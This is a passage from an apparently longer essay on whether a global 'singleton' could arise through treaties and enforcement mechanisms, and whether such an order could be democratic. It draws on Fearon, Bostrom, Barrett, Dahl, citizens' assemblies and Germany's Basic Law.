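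Under permanent retaliation, a single false alarm would end the agreement for good. Patient states could deter cheating with a shorter punishment. If δ is 0.9, two years of arming are enough, because a cheat would gain 1 and then lose 0.9 + 0.81. Slow detection is a more serious problem. A state that can cheat unnoticed for *k* years collects 4 in each of them, and permanent retaliation then deters it only if δ^*k* is at least one half. This requires a δ of at least 0.71 for two years and 0.93 for ten.

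This assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If one defection wins for good, the cheater gets 4 every year instead of 3, and restraint isn't worthwhile however patient the state is. If a defection has probability *w* of winning for good, restraint requires δ(1 − *w*) to be at least one half. Even a state that cared about the future almost as much as the present would cheat if it thought its chance of a decisive victory was much better than even.

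Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, a gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the one who shot him.

A smaller advantage from striking first need not prevent a peaceful settlement. Two states might dispute something worth 100 to each, with either having a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacked first and a 40 per cent chance if it were attacked. Striking first is then worth 20, so a peaceful division can hold if war would do more than 20 worth of damage to the two sides combined. Fearon doubts that this advantage alone has often caused wars. European leaders exaggerated the benefits of attacking first in July 1914, but they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the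 advantage more often leaves less room for compromise in a dispute that has other causes.

### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. If state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the same prize of 100 in a war that would cost each side 10, A expects to get 50 from fighting and B expects 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

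Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might miss such a bargain. One is private information. If A's army is better than B believes, and has an 85 per cent chance of winning, A will not accept less than 75. B thinks A's chance is only 60 per cent and will not give up more than 70. A could announce that it is stronger, but it would have a reason to say this even if it were weak. It could explain how it planned to win, but B would then prepare for that plan. Before the war of 1904–5, many Russian leaders held Japan's army in contempt, and Japan could not correct them without giving away some of its advantage.

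Technology might help. Assadi suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A nuclear power might one day use something similar to prove that it could survive an attack and strike back, without revealing where its weapons are. Assadi also warns that technology might make deception easier, and thinks it is too early to say which effect will be greater.

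The other reason is that governments cannot bind themselves. In Assadi's example, two countries both think the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so the obvious compromise would give it 60 per cent of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from making new demands.

This can lead to a war that both sides know is wasteful. Suppose the disputed land yields 1 a year and each side gives next year a weight of 0.9, so that owning the land for ever is worth 10. A war would do B damage worth 2. If B fights now, with a 40 per cent chance of winning, it expects 0.4 × 10 − 2, or 2. If it waits a year, and A's chance of victory rises to 75 per cent, fighting will be worth only 0.5 to B, and A will have no reason to offer B more than that. Even if A let B have all of this year's yield, B would get just 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 1.45, by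 waiting, so it attacks now. In Fearon's model, which these figures follow, a declining state fights because it expects to have to accept a much worse peace later, even if it does not fear an attack.

A lasting alliance of great powers would have to survive many such changes in strength, so this second obstacle is probably the more serious one for a would-be singleton. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, argues that both obstacles, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds a superintelligence. But Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength if this persuades its rivals not to attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that had gained territory let others have some as compensation. This is harder when the new strength is knowledge,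 which its owner cannot hand back.

### Inspection, deposits and machines

Inspection shortens the time a state can cheat unnoticed, but inspectors may learn military secrets. One answer is an "information barrier", a device that measures an object and reports only whether it is a nuclear warhead. The states would have to trust the device. In 2015 a programming competition, the Underhanded C Contest, asked entrants to write detector software that looked honest but could cheat. According to the account Assadi quotes, the winning program changed how much of the data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A country using such software could claim credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real warheads.

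Assadi reports a suggestion that this trick might not have worked in a programming language that lets people check mathematically what a program does. But the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved, and someone could tamper with the detector itself.

Another remedy is to make each state deposit a large sum of money in advance and forfeit it if it cheats. The political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed this for environmental treaties, and Assadi thinks peace treaties could use it too. Nobody would then have to collect a fine from a government that refuses to pay. The deposit would need to be larger than the gain from cheating. If δ is 0.9 and a defection wins for good, the cheating state gains an extra 1 every year, worth 10 in total, so its deposit would have to be worth more than three years' benefits of peace. A conqueror might also be able to take back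 its own deposit and seize everyone else's.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion that Russia's central bank had kept abroad, and Russia fought on for years. This was close to a test of deposits, but it is weak evidence against them, because Russia did not know in advance from any treaty that it would lose the money. Still, it suggests that even a very large sum may not change the mind of a government that thinks its vital interests are involved.

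Someone would also have to hold the money. No great power would leave it with a rival, and a small neutral country might give in to threats. Assadi mentions escrow services that use cryptography instead of a bank. Their users are now mostly criminals, such as those who collect ransoms for stolen data, but he thinks such services might become reliable enough for states. Software could release the money automatically if someone broke the treaty, but the parties would still need a judge or a set of instruments they all trusted to establish that a breach had occurred.

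Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that rivals could go further and jointly build machines to enforce their agreements. These "treaty bots" would act on their own, so a government could not later call them off. They might, for example, guard a uranium store and disable any equipment that someone tried to use for weapons. The trick from the 2015 contest would be far more dangerous here, since a hidden flaw could let one side use the bots as a weapon.

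The machines would also need to be strong enough for their task. A robot guarding one building could raise the alarm, but a great power could destroy it. A force that could defeat any of its makers would solve the commitment problem, but it would be hard to distinguish from the superintelligent machine that Bostrom counts as a singleton in its own right. Its makers would have to decide before switching it on whether anyone could ever correct its instructions.

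Some writers expect AI systems to make much more credible promises than governments can. Assadi describes an AI, capable of almost any human work, that would rewrite itself so that it had to keep its word, then prove this by showing its code to the other side. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably "behave as a single agent". If that were true, a world run by many such systems might be a singleton even if each served a different country.

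Assadi is not convinced. If these systems resembled today's neural networks, their code would consist largely of numbers, which they could interpret or deliberately change little better than people can inspect their own brains. He allows that they might redesign themselves to be easier to read so that others would trust them. Even then, a government could show its rivals one system while secretly running another, or later replace the one it had shown. A promise by an AI would bind a country only if outsiders could check the country's computers, which brings back the problem of inspection.

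### What agreements have achieved

The fishers of Alanya kept their agreement without any of these devices. According to Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), they did much of their monitoring simply by following the rotation. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot went there early, saw at once if somebody else had taken it, and had a strong reason to defend his place. The fishers settled most disputes in the coffeehouse. Assadi adds that farmers in Switzerland and Japan have maintained similar arrangements for common land for centuries.

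These cases are encouraging, but the state did have some role in Alanya. Each year the fishers left a copy of their list of fishing spots with the mayor and the local police, and Turkish law gave their cooperative some authority over local arrangements. The state would presumably have imprisoned a fisher who attacked his neighbours with a gun, but states have no such protection from one another.

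In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett assumed that any country could leave a treaty and that the rest would then do whatever was best for them. A simple version of his model shows why this keeps treaties small. Each of 193 countries can cut its pollution, which costs that country 3.5 and benefits every country, including itself, by 1. If all of them cut, each gains a net 189.5.

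Three countries would not cut pollution together, because each would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 3. Four would, because each would gain 0.5, and none of them would leave, since the other three would then stop. A fifth country would gain 4 by staying out but only 1.5 by joining, so the treaty ends up with four members. If cutting pollution were more expensive, the treaty could attract more members, because it would take more countries to make cooperation worthwhile, but there would also be less to gain from it. Barrett found the same pattern in more realistic versions of the model, where treaties could have many members mainly when they achieved little more than countries would have done anyway.

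The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, seems to contradict this, because every country has joined it. One explanation is that the treaty reduced the benefits of staying out. Members stopped trading the banned chemicals with countries that had not joined, and later refused to buy some products containing them, such as refrigerators, from those countries.

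In the pollution example, suppose trade with each partner is worth 0.05 and members trade only with other members. Joining still costs a country 2.5 more than it gains from its own cuts. It also loses trade with non-members but gains trade with members. Once more than 121 others have joined, the trade gained exceeds the trade lost by more than 2.5, so every remaining country has a reason to join. Until then, countries have a reason to wait. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by coming into force only when at least 11 countries, which together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals, had ratified it.

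Under the treaty, countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. In 2025 the ozone hole over Antarctica was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to the US agencies NASA and NOAA. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

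The treaty also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years. Air measurements pointed to eastern China as the main source. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. No country had to use military force, and the delay did limited harm because the ozone layer changes slowly.

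Protecting the ozone layer was easier than disarmament, partly because a secret stock of refrigerants would not help one country conquer the others. The countries that produced most of the ozone-depleting chemicals also had a strong interest in protecting their people from skin cancer, and American officials estimated that the United States would gain even if it acted alone. Companies developed substitutes, and richer countries paid much of the cost for poorer ones.

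Most treaties appear to have done much worse. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators could choose that showed promise for making such treaties more effective.

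The review may underestimate the effects of some treaties. Many studies compare countries that joined with countries that did not, but a treaty can change how both groups behave, and once every country has joined, none are left for comparison. Even so, the exceptions fit Barrett's model well. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners can retaliate by restricting access to their markets, which may even please their own producers. Governments usually have no similar reason to act when another country mistreats its citizens.

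### The right to leave

Even a treaty that everyone obeys may allow its members to withdraw. Under Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, a country can withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, though it has to give three months' notice and explain its reasons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, since it had only one day of notice left. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

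An exit clause seems incompatible with Bostrom's requirement that a singleton be able to defeat any internal threat to its existence and supremacy. A member that can leave whenever it likes and build the forbidden weapon is such a threat. Deleting the clause would not help much, though. The US Constitution has no exit clause, and eleven states tried to leave anyway. The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to secede, but this made no difference for decades because Moscow could have stopped any republic that tried. The republics all left once Moscow was too weak to stop them.

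Whether members may leave therefore matters less than whether the others can act before a former member becomes dangerous. If a country needed two years to build a weapon after withdrawing, and the others could reliably stop it within one, the right to leave would be harmless. The Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees much less warning. Members may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection, so a country can legally do most of the work toward a weapon and then withdraw. A stricter treaty could ban enrichment by individual countries, or require a country that leaves to return any equipment it acquired as a member.

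The others would also need the strength and the will to act. They had more than three years between North Korea's withdrawal and its first nuclear test, but they never agreed to use force against a country whose artillery could hit the South Korean capital. Against the United States, Russia or China, they would have no safe way to act. A treaty among today's nuclear powers would therefore fail Bostrom's test with or without an exit clause. It might pass after deep disarmament, when any country that left would have to build its arsenal from nothing and the rest could rearm together.

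### Dangers from individuals

A treaty can bind governments, but some dangers might come from private citizens. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could not be deterred, there would be more than 8,000 such people today.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world like ours, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no one can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or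 the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Danger | Who would cause it | Would it need close policing of individuals? | Would it need coordination among states? |
|---|---|---|---|
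| Weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make | A few people who want to destroy | Yes, everywhere | Yes, if any state is unwilling to police |
| A first strike that pays | Powerful states | No | Yes |
| Pollution far worse than today's | Millions of people, each doing slight harm | Usually not | Yes |
| An experiment with a hidden danger | Careful people with bad luck | No | It would not help if everyone misjudged the risk |

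Binding agreements apply most obviously to the second and third rows. Bostrom notes that better domestic surveillance might even make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their own people. Pollution is easier to police, because dangerous amounts take time to build up and governments can punish offenders afterwards. It does not matter if a few offenders escape, as CFC-11 shows.

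For weapons that anyone could make, catching offenders afterwards would be useless. Bostrom describes the surveillance that might be necessary instead. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would watch for suspicious behaviour, and officers would review the recordings and send the police if needed. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

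In principle, national police forces could do this work under common rules, but together they would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If each of 193 countries had a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe in a given year, and their failures were independent, the world would have an 82 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for one year and a 15 per cent chance of avoiding it for ten. With 99.99 per cent reliability, the ten-year chance would be 82 per cent. A world police force would not necessarily do better, since it would have to watch the same people and might make the same mistake everywhere.

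Governments already police some crimes under common rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which a group of leading economies set up in 1989, publishes standards against money laundering that most countries have promised to apply. Experts from other governments review each country's performance, and foreign banks may avoid dealing with countries on the task force's blacklist. This pressure has persuaded many governments to pass new laws. But the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that the authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Governments would presumably try harder to prevent the destruction of cities, but having the right laws is very far from stopping nearly every offender.

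A single government that refused to take part could make everyone else's efforts useless. It might have good reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates, except that the danger to others would be far greater. National police could be enough only if all countries were willing, or if the willing ones could force the others to comply. A coalition that relied on force would have to be able to overrule any government on this subject, though it could leave governments alone on most others.

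Bostrom accepts that the world dealt successfully with the ozone layer. He is much less hopeful about harder problems because decades of effort brought only limited nuclear disarmament, even though the danger was obvious and the weapons had cost more than $10 trillion. Negotiations can also take decades, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days, so he thinks it would be risky to wait for the danger to appear before making an agreement. For the same reason, governments would have to build the surveillance system before they knew whether they needed it.

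In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept such a system, and suspects there are other solutions. He also asks whether surveillance could come with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats while protecting people's liberties. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance" and admits developing it would take a great deal of work. He finds some hope in how badly governments have designed past surveillance, usually with little outside oversight and without dividing the work among people with different motives.

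Bostrom suggests a similar safeguard, in which several independent parties would have to give permission before anyone could use the system, each seeing only the information it needed. If some of those parties were foreign, they could also check that a government was doing the policing it had promised. Governments that now keep their intelligence services secret even from their own parliaments would have to let rivals inspect those services.

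## Whether such coordination could be democratic

Foreign inspectors might prevent abuse of a surveillance system, but they would answer to their own governments, not to the people under surveillance. Bostrom writes that a singleton's goals and actions "could be decided by its inhabitants or their elected representatives". He doesn't say how, and some of the forms he lists have no offices to run for.

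For such an order to be democratic, people would need at least three things: an equal say over its goals, control over which questions come up for decision, and the power to reverse decisions, including those about who holds office. Without the power to reverse decisions, people could be bound for ever by the result of one fair vote.

| | Equal say over goals | Control of the agenda | Power to reverse decisions |
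|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Everyone's goals prevail, but nobody votes on them | Nobody has it | People can change their minds, but not together |
| Self-enforcing code | Those with the most help to withhold count for most | Nobody has it, unless the code has judges | Very hard if everyone punishes dissent |
| Agreement among states | Depends on how states vote and whether their people elect them | Governments have it | Requires other governments' consent, or withdrawal |

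Coordination through shared values may not be democratic, though it can seem the most democratic of the three because nobody is outvoted. In *European Democracy and Cosmopolitan Democracy* (2011), edited by Daniele Archibugi and Guido Montani, the political scientist Hans Agné argues that people in modern societies form political opinions independently, so explicit consensus is more likely where they are not free. If one government controlled every school on Earth, everyone might get what they wanted without having had a say in what that was. Even if values converged freely, anyone who grew up to disagree would have nowhere to take the complaint.

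A code that no one can repeal does not meet the last demand. Its followers could elect a body to amend it, but the code would then be only as democratic as that body. Agreements among states at least start with institutions that already hold votes.

### Votes for states and votes for people

The United Nations General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, and important questions need a two-thirds majority, which is 129 states if every member votes. The table shows what different groups could do under this rule, using the UN's population projections for 2025, when the world had about 8.2 billion people.

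| Group of states | People | Share of humanity | Power under one vote per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 129 least populous | 720 million | 9% | Can pass any measure |
| The 65 least populous | 77 million | 0.9% | Can block any measure |
| The 64 most populous | 7.5 billion | 91% | Cannot block a measure the others support |

So states with less than a tenth of the world's people could outvote all the rest. This does little harm now because most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding, but it would matter a great deal if the Assembly could tax or redraw borders.

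Weighting votes by population would produce a different imbalance. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil have just over half of the world's people, so those seven governments could outvote the other 186. The European Union combines the two principles by requiring most decisions of its member governments to have the support of 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the people. A worldwide rule that required two thirds of both would prevent either a few populous states or many small ones from imposing their will. But India and China together could block any measure, and so could the 65 smallest states. Since repealing a law would need the same majorities as passing it, mistakes would be hard to correct.

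Neither rule gives people a say if their government ignores them, however many votes that government has. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, an economist's contribution to a 1999 book on democracy, points out that the members of international organisations differ vastly in population and are usually not all democracies. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that 72 per cent of humanity lived in autocracies in 2024. That figure includes India, whose government rejects the classification, but it would still be more than half without India.

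### Dahl's doubts

The political scientist Robert Dahl, whose chapter prompted that comment, thought the problem went beyond voting rules. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he concludes that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He considers democracy both as popular control over government decisions and as a system of fundamental rights, and his main doubts are about popular control.

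Dahl argues that even in existing democracies, citizens have little influence over foreign policy, because the issues are complicated and remote from their lives, and leaders usually settle them among themselves. Citizens do sometimes intervene, as in 1994, when Norwegians voted against joining the European Union although their government wanted to join. But this took a long public campaign in a country with its own parties, newspapers and elections. International organisations mostly lack such institutions, so Dahl expects popular control to be even harder there.

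He also saw a dilemma about size. A larger political unit can deal with problems that a smaller one can't, but each citizen has less influence in it. If everyone on Earth addressed a meeting for one second each, the meeting would last about 260 years. Electing representatives only partly solves this problem. A world parliament of 1,000 members would have one for every 8.2 million people, while each member of the US House of Representatives had about 760,000 constituents at the 2020 census. The parliament would need nearly 11,000 members to match that ratio.

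The losers of a vote also need a reason to accept the result. They accept it more readily if they feel they belong with the winners, and Dahl doubts that an international organisation could create such a common identity soon. A survey from around 2000 gives him some support. Only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world, while 38 per cent put their nation first and 47 per cent their locality.

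Dahl would keep international organisations, but he recommends treating them as "bureaucratic bargaining systems" and weighing what they achieve against their harm to democracy. On this view, a singleton built out of treaties might be well worth having, but it should not be called democratic.

One reply is that Dahl sets the standard too high. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, in *Is There a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?* (2004), argues that critics should compare international institutions with real democracies, which leave many decisions to judges and central bankers. That comparison is fair for existing institutions, but delegation would be much harder to justify in a singleton. A national parliament can usually change a central bank's powers, and a government that dislikes an international organisation can usually leave it. A singleton's officials would have no parliament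 above them unless somebody created one, and no member could leave without the officials' permission.

### Democracy without a world state

Archibugi and the political theorist David Held have proposed cosmopolitan democracy, a programme for making world politics more accountable and open to participation. In an essay in the 2011 collection, they describe it as a framework for many reforms rather than a single grand plan. For example, states could give foreign residents the same political rights as citizens. The International Court of Justice, which usually needs both sides' consent to hear a dispute, could have compulsory jurisdiction.

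Their most ambitious proposal is a world parliamentary assembly like the European Parliament. It would probably have no effective powers at first, but it could debate urgent problems and represent people whom governments neglect, such as refugees and ethnic minorities. It might also help settle who should have a say on questions that cross borders. For example, shareholders, workers, consumers and the citizens of oil-producing countries all have a stake in the oil industry, but it isn't at all obvious how much weight each should get.

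Dahl's argument has less force against a programme of this kind, which does not need to produce a full democracy. *La democracia cosmopolita* (2004), an earlier statement of the idea, treats democracy as a process rather than a set of norms and procedures. The European Parliament shows that an international institution can become much more democratic over time. It began in 1952 as a weak assembly of national politicians. Voters have elected it directly since 1979, and most EU laws now need its approval. But turnout gives Dahl some support, since it fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to 43 per cent in 2014 and was still only 51 per cent in 2024.

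There has been much less progress at the world level. Archibugi and Held admit that two decades of proposals had brought "very modest results", and that democratic governments as well as autocratic ones opposed reform. The sociologist Alberto Martinelli suggests a reason in *From World System to World Society?* (2005). He argues that disadvantaged groups within democratic countries could offer the state their loyalty in exchange for equal rights. The world's poorest people have no comparable global institution to bargain with.

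John Dryzek and colleagues put less emphasis on elections. In *Deliberative Global Governance* (2019), they argue that the most important thing is for everyone affected to be able to take part in discussion that influences what institutions do. They would open up treaty negotiations and scientific assessments, and add citizens' assemblies and a global channel for dissent. Campaign groups would carry arguments from one forum to another. In earlier work, Dryzek and others proposed filling a global assembly by lottery, partly because this would not require authoritarian governments to hold elections. A lottery also eases the problem of size by selecting a few hundred of the world's eight billion people, a small enough group to discuss a question properly.

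But good discussion doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop an arms race. Archibugi and Held are sceptical of giving coercive powers to institutions above the state, and hope that a judgment against an aggressor would carry weight without enforcement. It might, but a great power could still ignore it. These proposals would not create a singleton, though they could make one more democratic if something else held it together.

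### A universal republic

In *The Universal Republic* (2024), the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi argues for joining democracy and coercive power in one institution. The title comes from an idea of the 1790s. Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian member of France's revolutionary parliament, wanted a republic of all the world's individuals with an elected assembly. Robespierre accused Cloots, who was later guillotined, of preferring to be a citizen of the world rather than of France.

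The modern version would be a federal state that left most decisions to national and local governments. It could raise taxes and enforce its laws, though it could share both powers with lower levels. Citizens would choose its key officials in free and frequent elections, and could form organisations and criticise the state. It could start without including everyone, but any population could join on equal terms if it elected its representatives freely. It would also need enough resources to protect its citizens from outsiders. Most people would call this a world government, and if it had no rivals left, it would also be a singleton.

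Immanuel Kant feared that a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Koenig-Archibugi thinks people have repeated this worry for two centuries without testing it, so he looks at how long democracy has lasted in most of the world's countries over 120 years. He uses the lasso, a statistical technique that starts with many possible predictors, such as a country's wealth or its mix of cultures, and drops those that add little. He then imagines a country with the characteristics of the whole world and calculates how long its democracy should last. From this and other evidence, including opinion surveys, he concludes that a universal republic is viable and achievable, though he doesn't estimate how likely it is to come about.

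The method improves on quoting Kant, but it extrapolates far beyond its data. No country in the data had more than about a fifth of the world's population, and every one had neighbours to which dissidents could flee and which might cut off aid or trade after a coup. We can't use a model based on those countries to predict what would happen to a democracy with no outside world.

Koenig-Archibugi also argues that a universal republic would turn people's preferences into policy better than a network of separate democratic bodies would, because what people want on one issue often depends on what happens on another. In a hypothetical example, three equal blocs of voters consider three expensive programmes. Each bloc wants two of them and thinks that paying for all three would be the worst result because it would bankrupt everyone.

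| | Vaccines | Sea walls | Clean power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a separate body decides on each programme and everyone votes in line with their favourite combination, all three programmes pass by two votes to one, which is the outcome every voter most wanted to avoid. A single parliament could vote on whole packages, and it would unanimously choose any package of two programmes over all three, though it might still have trouble choosing which two. Separate bodies could also avoid this outcome by first agreeing on a common budget, but they would then need a way to settle disputes about the budget, which would make them somewhat more like a common parliament.

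### The Global Assembly

In 2021 a group of scientists, activists and others tried out a small part of Dryzek's programme by organising the first global citizens' assembly, to coincide with COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Mellier and Wilson (2023) describe it as an attempt to create a blueprint for a new institution of global governance, led by a representative group of citizens free from undue influence.

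The core of the Global Assembly was 100 people chosen through two lotteries. The organisers first drew 100 places, giving densely populated places a higher chance. Local partners recruited candidates nearby, and a second lottery chose among them so that the group would roughly match the makeup of the world's population. Other people ran their own community assemblies with a step-by-step toolkit from the Global Assembly.

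The members were asked how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. They spent 68 hours on this over 11 weeks, according to the evaluation report *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023). They heard from experts, talked in small groups with facilitators, and met in full sessions. Participants including workers from India, China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo read out their declaration in Glasgow on 1 November, according to Bürgerrat's *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021). The members kept revising it for several weeks and approved the final text by majority vote on 18 December, after the conference ended. According to the Global Assembly's own summary, the text begins by asking all governments and people to enforce the Paris Agreement, with citizens helping to monitor it.

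A lottery gives people an equal chance of having a say, not an equal say. With 100 seats, each person's chance was about one in 79 million. In a simple lottery, a country with 1 per cent of the world's people would have a 37 per cent chance of getting no seat. The sample is better at reflecting broad opinion. If 60 per cent of humanity held some view, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that fewer than half of 100 randomly chosen people held it. If 55 per cent held it, the chance would rise to 13 per cent, so 100 people are too few to settle a close question.

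The Global Assembly's organisers chose the question. Its members could not make or reverse any policy, and the governments in Glasgow had no obligation to respond. Elstub, Sanchez and Sari, in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence*, report that initial verdicts found limited impact, partly because the event was so hard to run and global climate governance is so complicated.

An Irish citizens' assembly was about the same size as the global one, but it advised a state that could act on its recommendations. In 2017 its 99 citizens and chair recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee considered the proposals, the government called a referendum, and in 2018 two thirds of voters supported repeal. The organisers of the 2021 event have since promoted a Global Citizens' Assembly "for COP30 and beyond", linked to the UN climate conference held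 in Brazil in November 2025. A permanent assembly could follow up its recommendations, but it would still depend on governments to carry them out.

### Whether citizens could vote to end it

In the fourteenth century Marsilius of Padua argued that a universal empire was legitimate only if the people under it, including craftsmen and labourers, could withdraw their consent. That condition seems to conflict with Bostrom's definition, since a vote to abolish a singleton looks like one of the internal threats a singleton must be able to defeat.

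National constitutions face a milder version of the problem. Some protect the political order from being changed or abolished from within, which is called entrenchment. One of the best-known examples is Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Parliament can usually amend the Basic Law with two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that would affect the country's division into federal states, the states' part in making laws, or certain basic principles, including human dignity and democratic government, so even a unanimous parliament could not lawfully abolish elections.

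The Basic Law's drafters had good reason for this limit. In March 1933, after the arrest of many Communist members, the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Article 79(3) therefore limits a majority's power to reverse decisions so that no majority can take that power away from the next.

The Basic Law also allows for its own replacement. Under Article 146, it ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany could not join a European federal state without such a decision by the people. Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution would still have to respect the protected principles.

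A world constitution could copy both articles by entrenching elections and free speech while allowing the world's people to dissolve the order through a demanding procedure. This would fit Bostrom's definition if the citizens were part of the agency at the highest level, because their vote would then be that agency's own decision to stop, much as a king can abdicate without being defeated. If the highest agency were really a group of officials or a machine, the vote would be a threat that it could defeat, and the people would have to trust it not to do so.

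Germany's arrangements also depend on more than the text of the Basic Law. Judges, parties and newspapers would resist a government that ignored it, and other countries might too. Under a singleton there would be no outside countries to do so. An order with the mind-control technologies that Bostrom mentions could hold a referendum on its own abolition every year and make people vote to keep it.

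It could also ban its opponents. The German court dissolved a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, because the Basic Law prohibits parties that seek to destroy the democratic order. In 2017 the court refused to ban another far-right party because it thought the party shared that aim but was too weak to achieve it. A world court might be tempted to treat any party that favoured ending the global arrangement as a danger to peace. Members of a banned party would then have no outside country in which to publish and organise, as exiled Germans could.

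Even an honest vote to dissolve the order would be risky. If the order had kept the peace by preventing anyone from building nuclear weapons, every region would have a reason to start building them as soon as dissolution seemed likely. A long delay before dissolution would give people time to negotiate new treaties, but also give cheats time to prepare. If a simple majority could dissolve the order, 51 per cent of humanity could expose the other 49 per cent to a new arms race. If dissolution required two thirds, just over a third could keep the order in place against everyone else's wishes.

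### Who decides what counts as a danger

A government can avoid elections without abolishing them by persuading people that an emergency is too serious to wait for a vote. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) warns that the threat of human extinction would be a perfect excuse. The United States passed the Patriot Act just 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fear of a sudden nuclear war led it to let the president alone order a nuclear strike. The paper also cites a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive had used more emergency powers, even allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. That is only a correlation, and governments that use more emergency powers may be worse at handling disasters for other reasons.

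Cremer and Kemp also criticise the people who study such dangers, including Bostrom. They argue that an unrepresentative minority has dominated the field and defined its subject in terms of its own values. Much of this work treats a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, like extinction. By that definition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would be a disaster. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They note that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of an association for people who hope to transcend human biology, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men.

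Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true. They object to letting such a small group choose which risks everyone else should run, when its ideas already reach prime ministers and the United Nations. They want citizens' assemblies to examine the field's policy recommendations, and a wider public to then decide whether to approve them. For a singleton, this would mean asking people whether they wanted one before anyone started building it. Scholars could still write about the idea, even if it were unpopular.

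One of Cremer and Kemp's reasons is that diverse groups make better judgments. They rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied team of problem solvers can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best ones tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. But Hong and Page's model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution, and Cremer and Kemp insist that people disagree about this when they think about humanity's future. The result supports including more people in judging how likely a catastrophe is, but it offers less help in choosing between a rich future and an equal one.

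They also see democracy as a fail-safe, since voters are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill many of them. But this fail-safe protects only people who can vote. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of the strike even when it would kill two million civilians. Those civilians could not have voted in an American election, but they would have had a vote in a universal republic.

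## Whether different economic, social and political systems could survive

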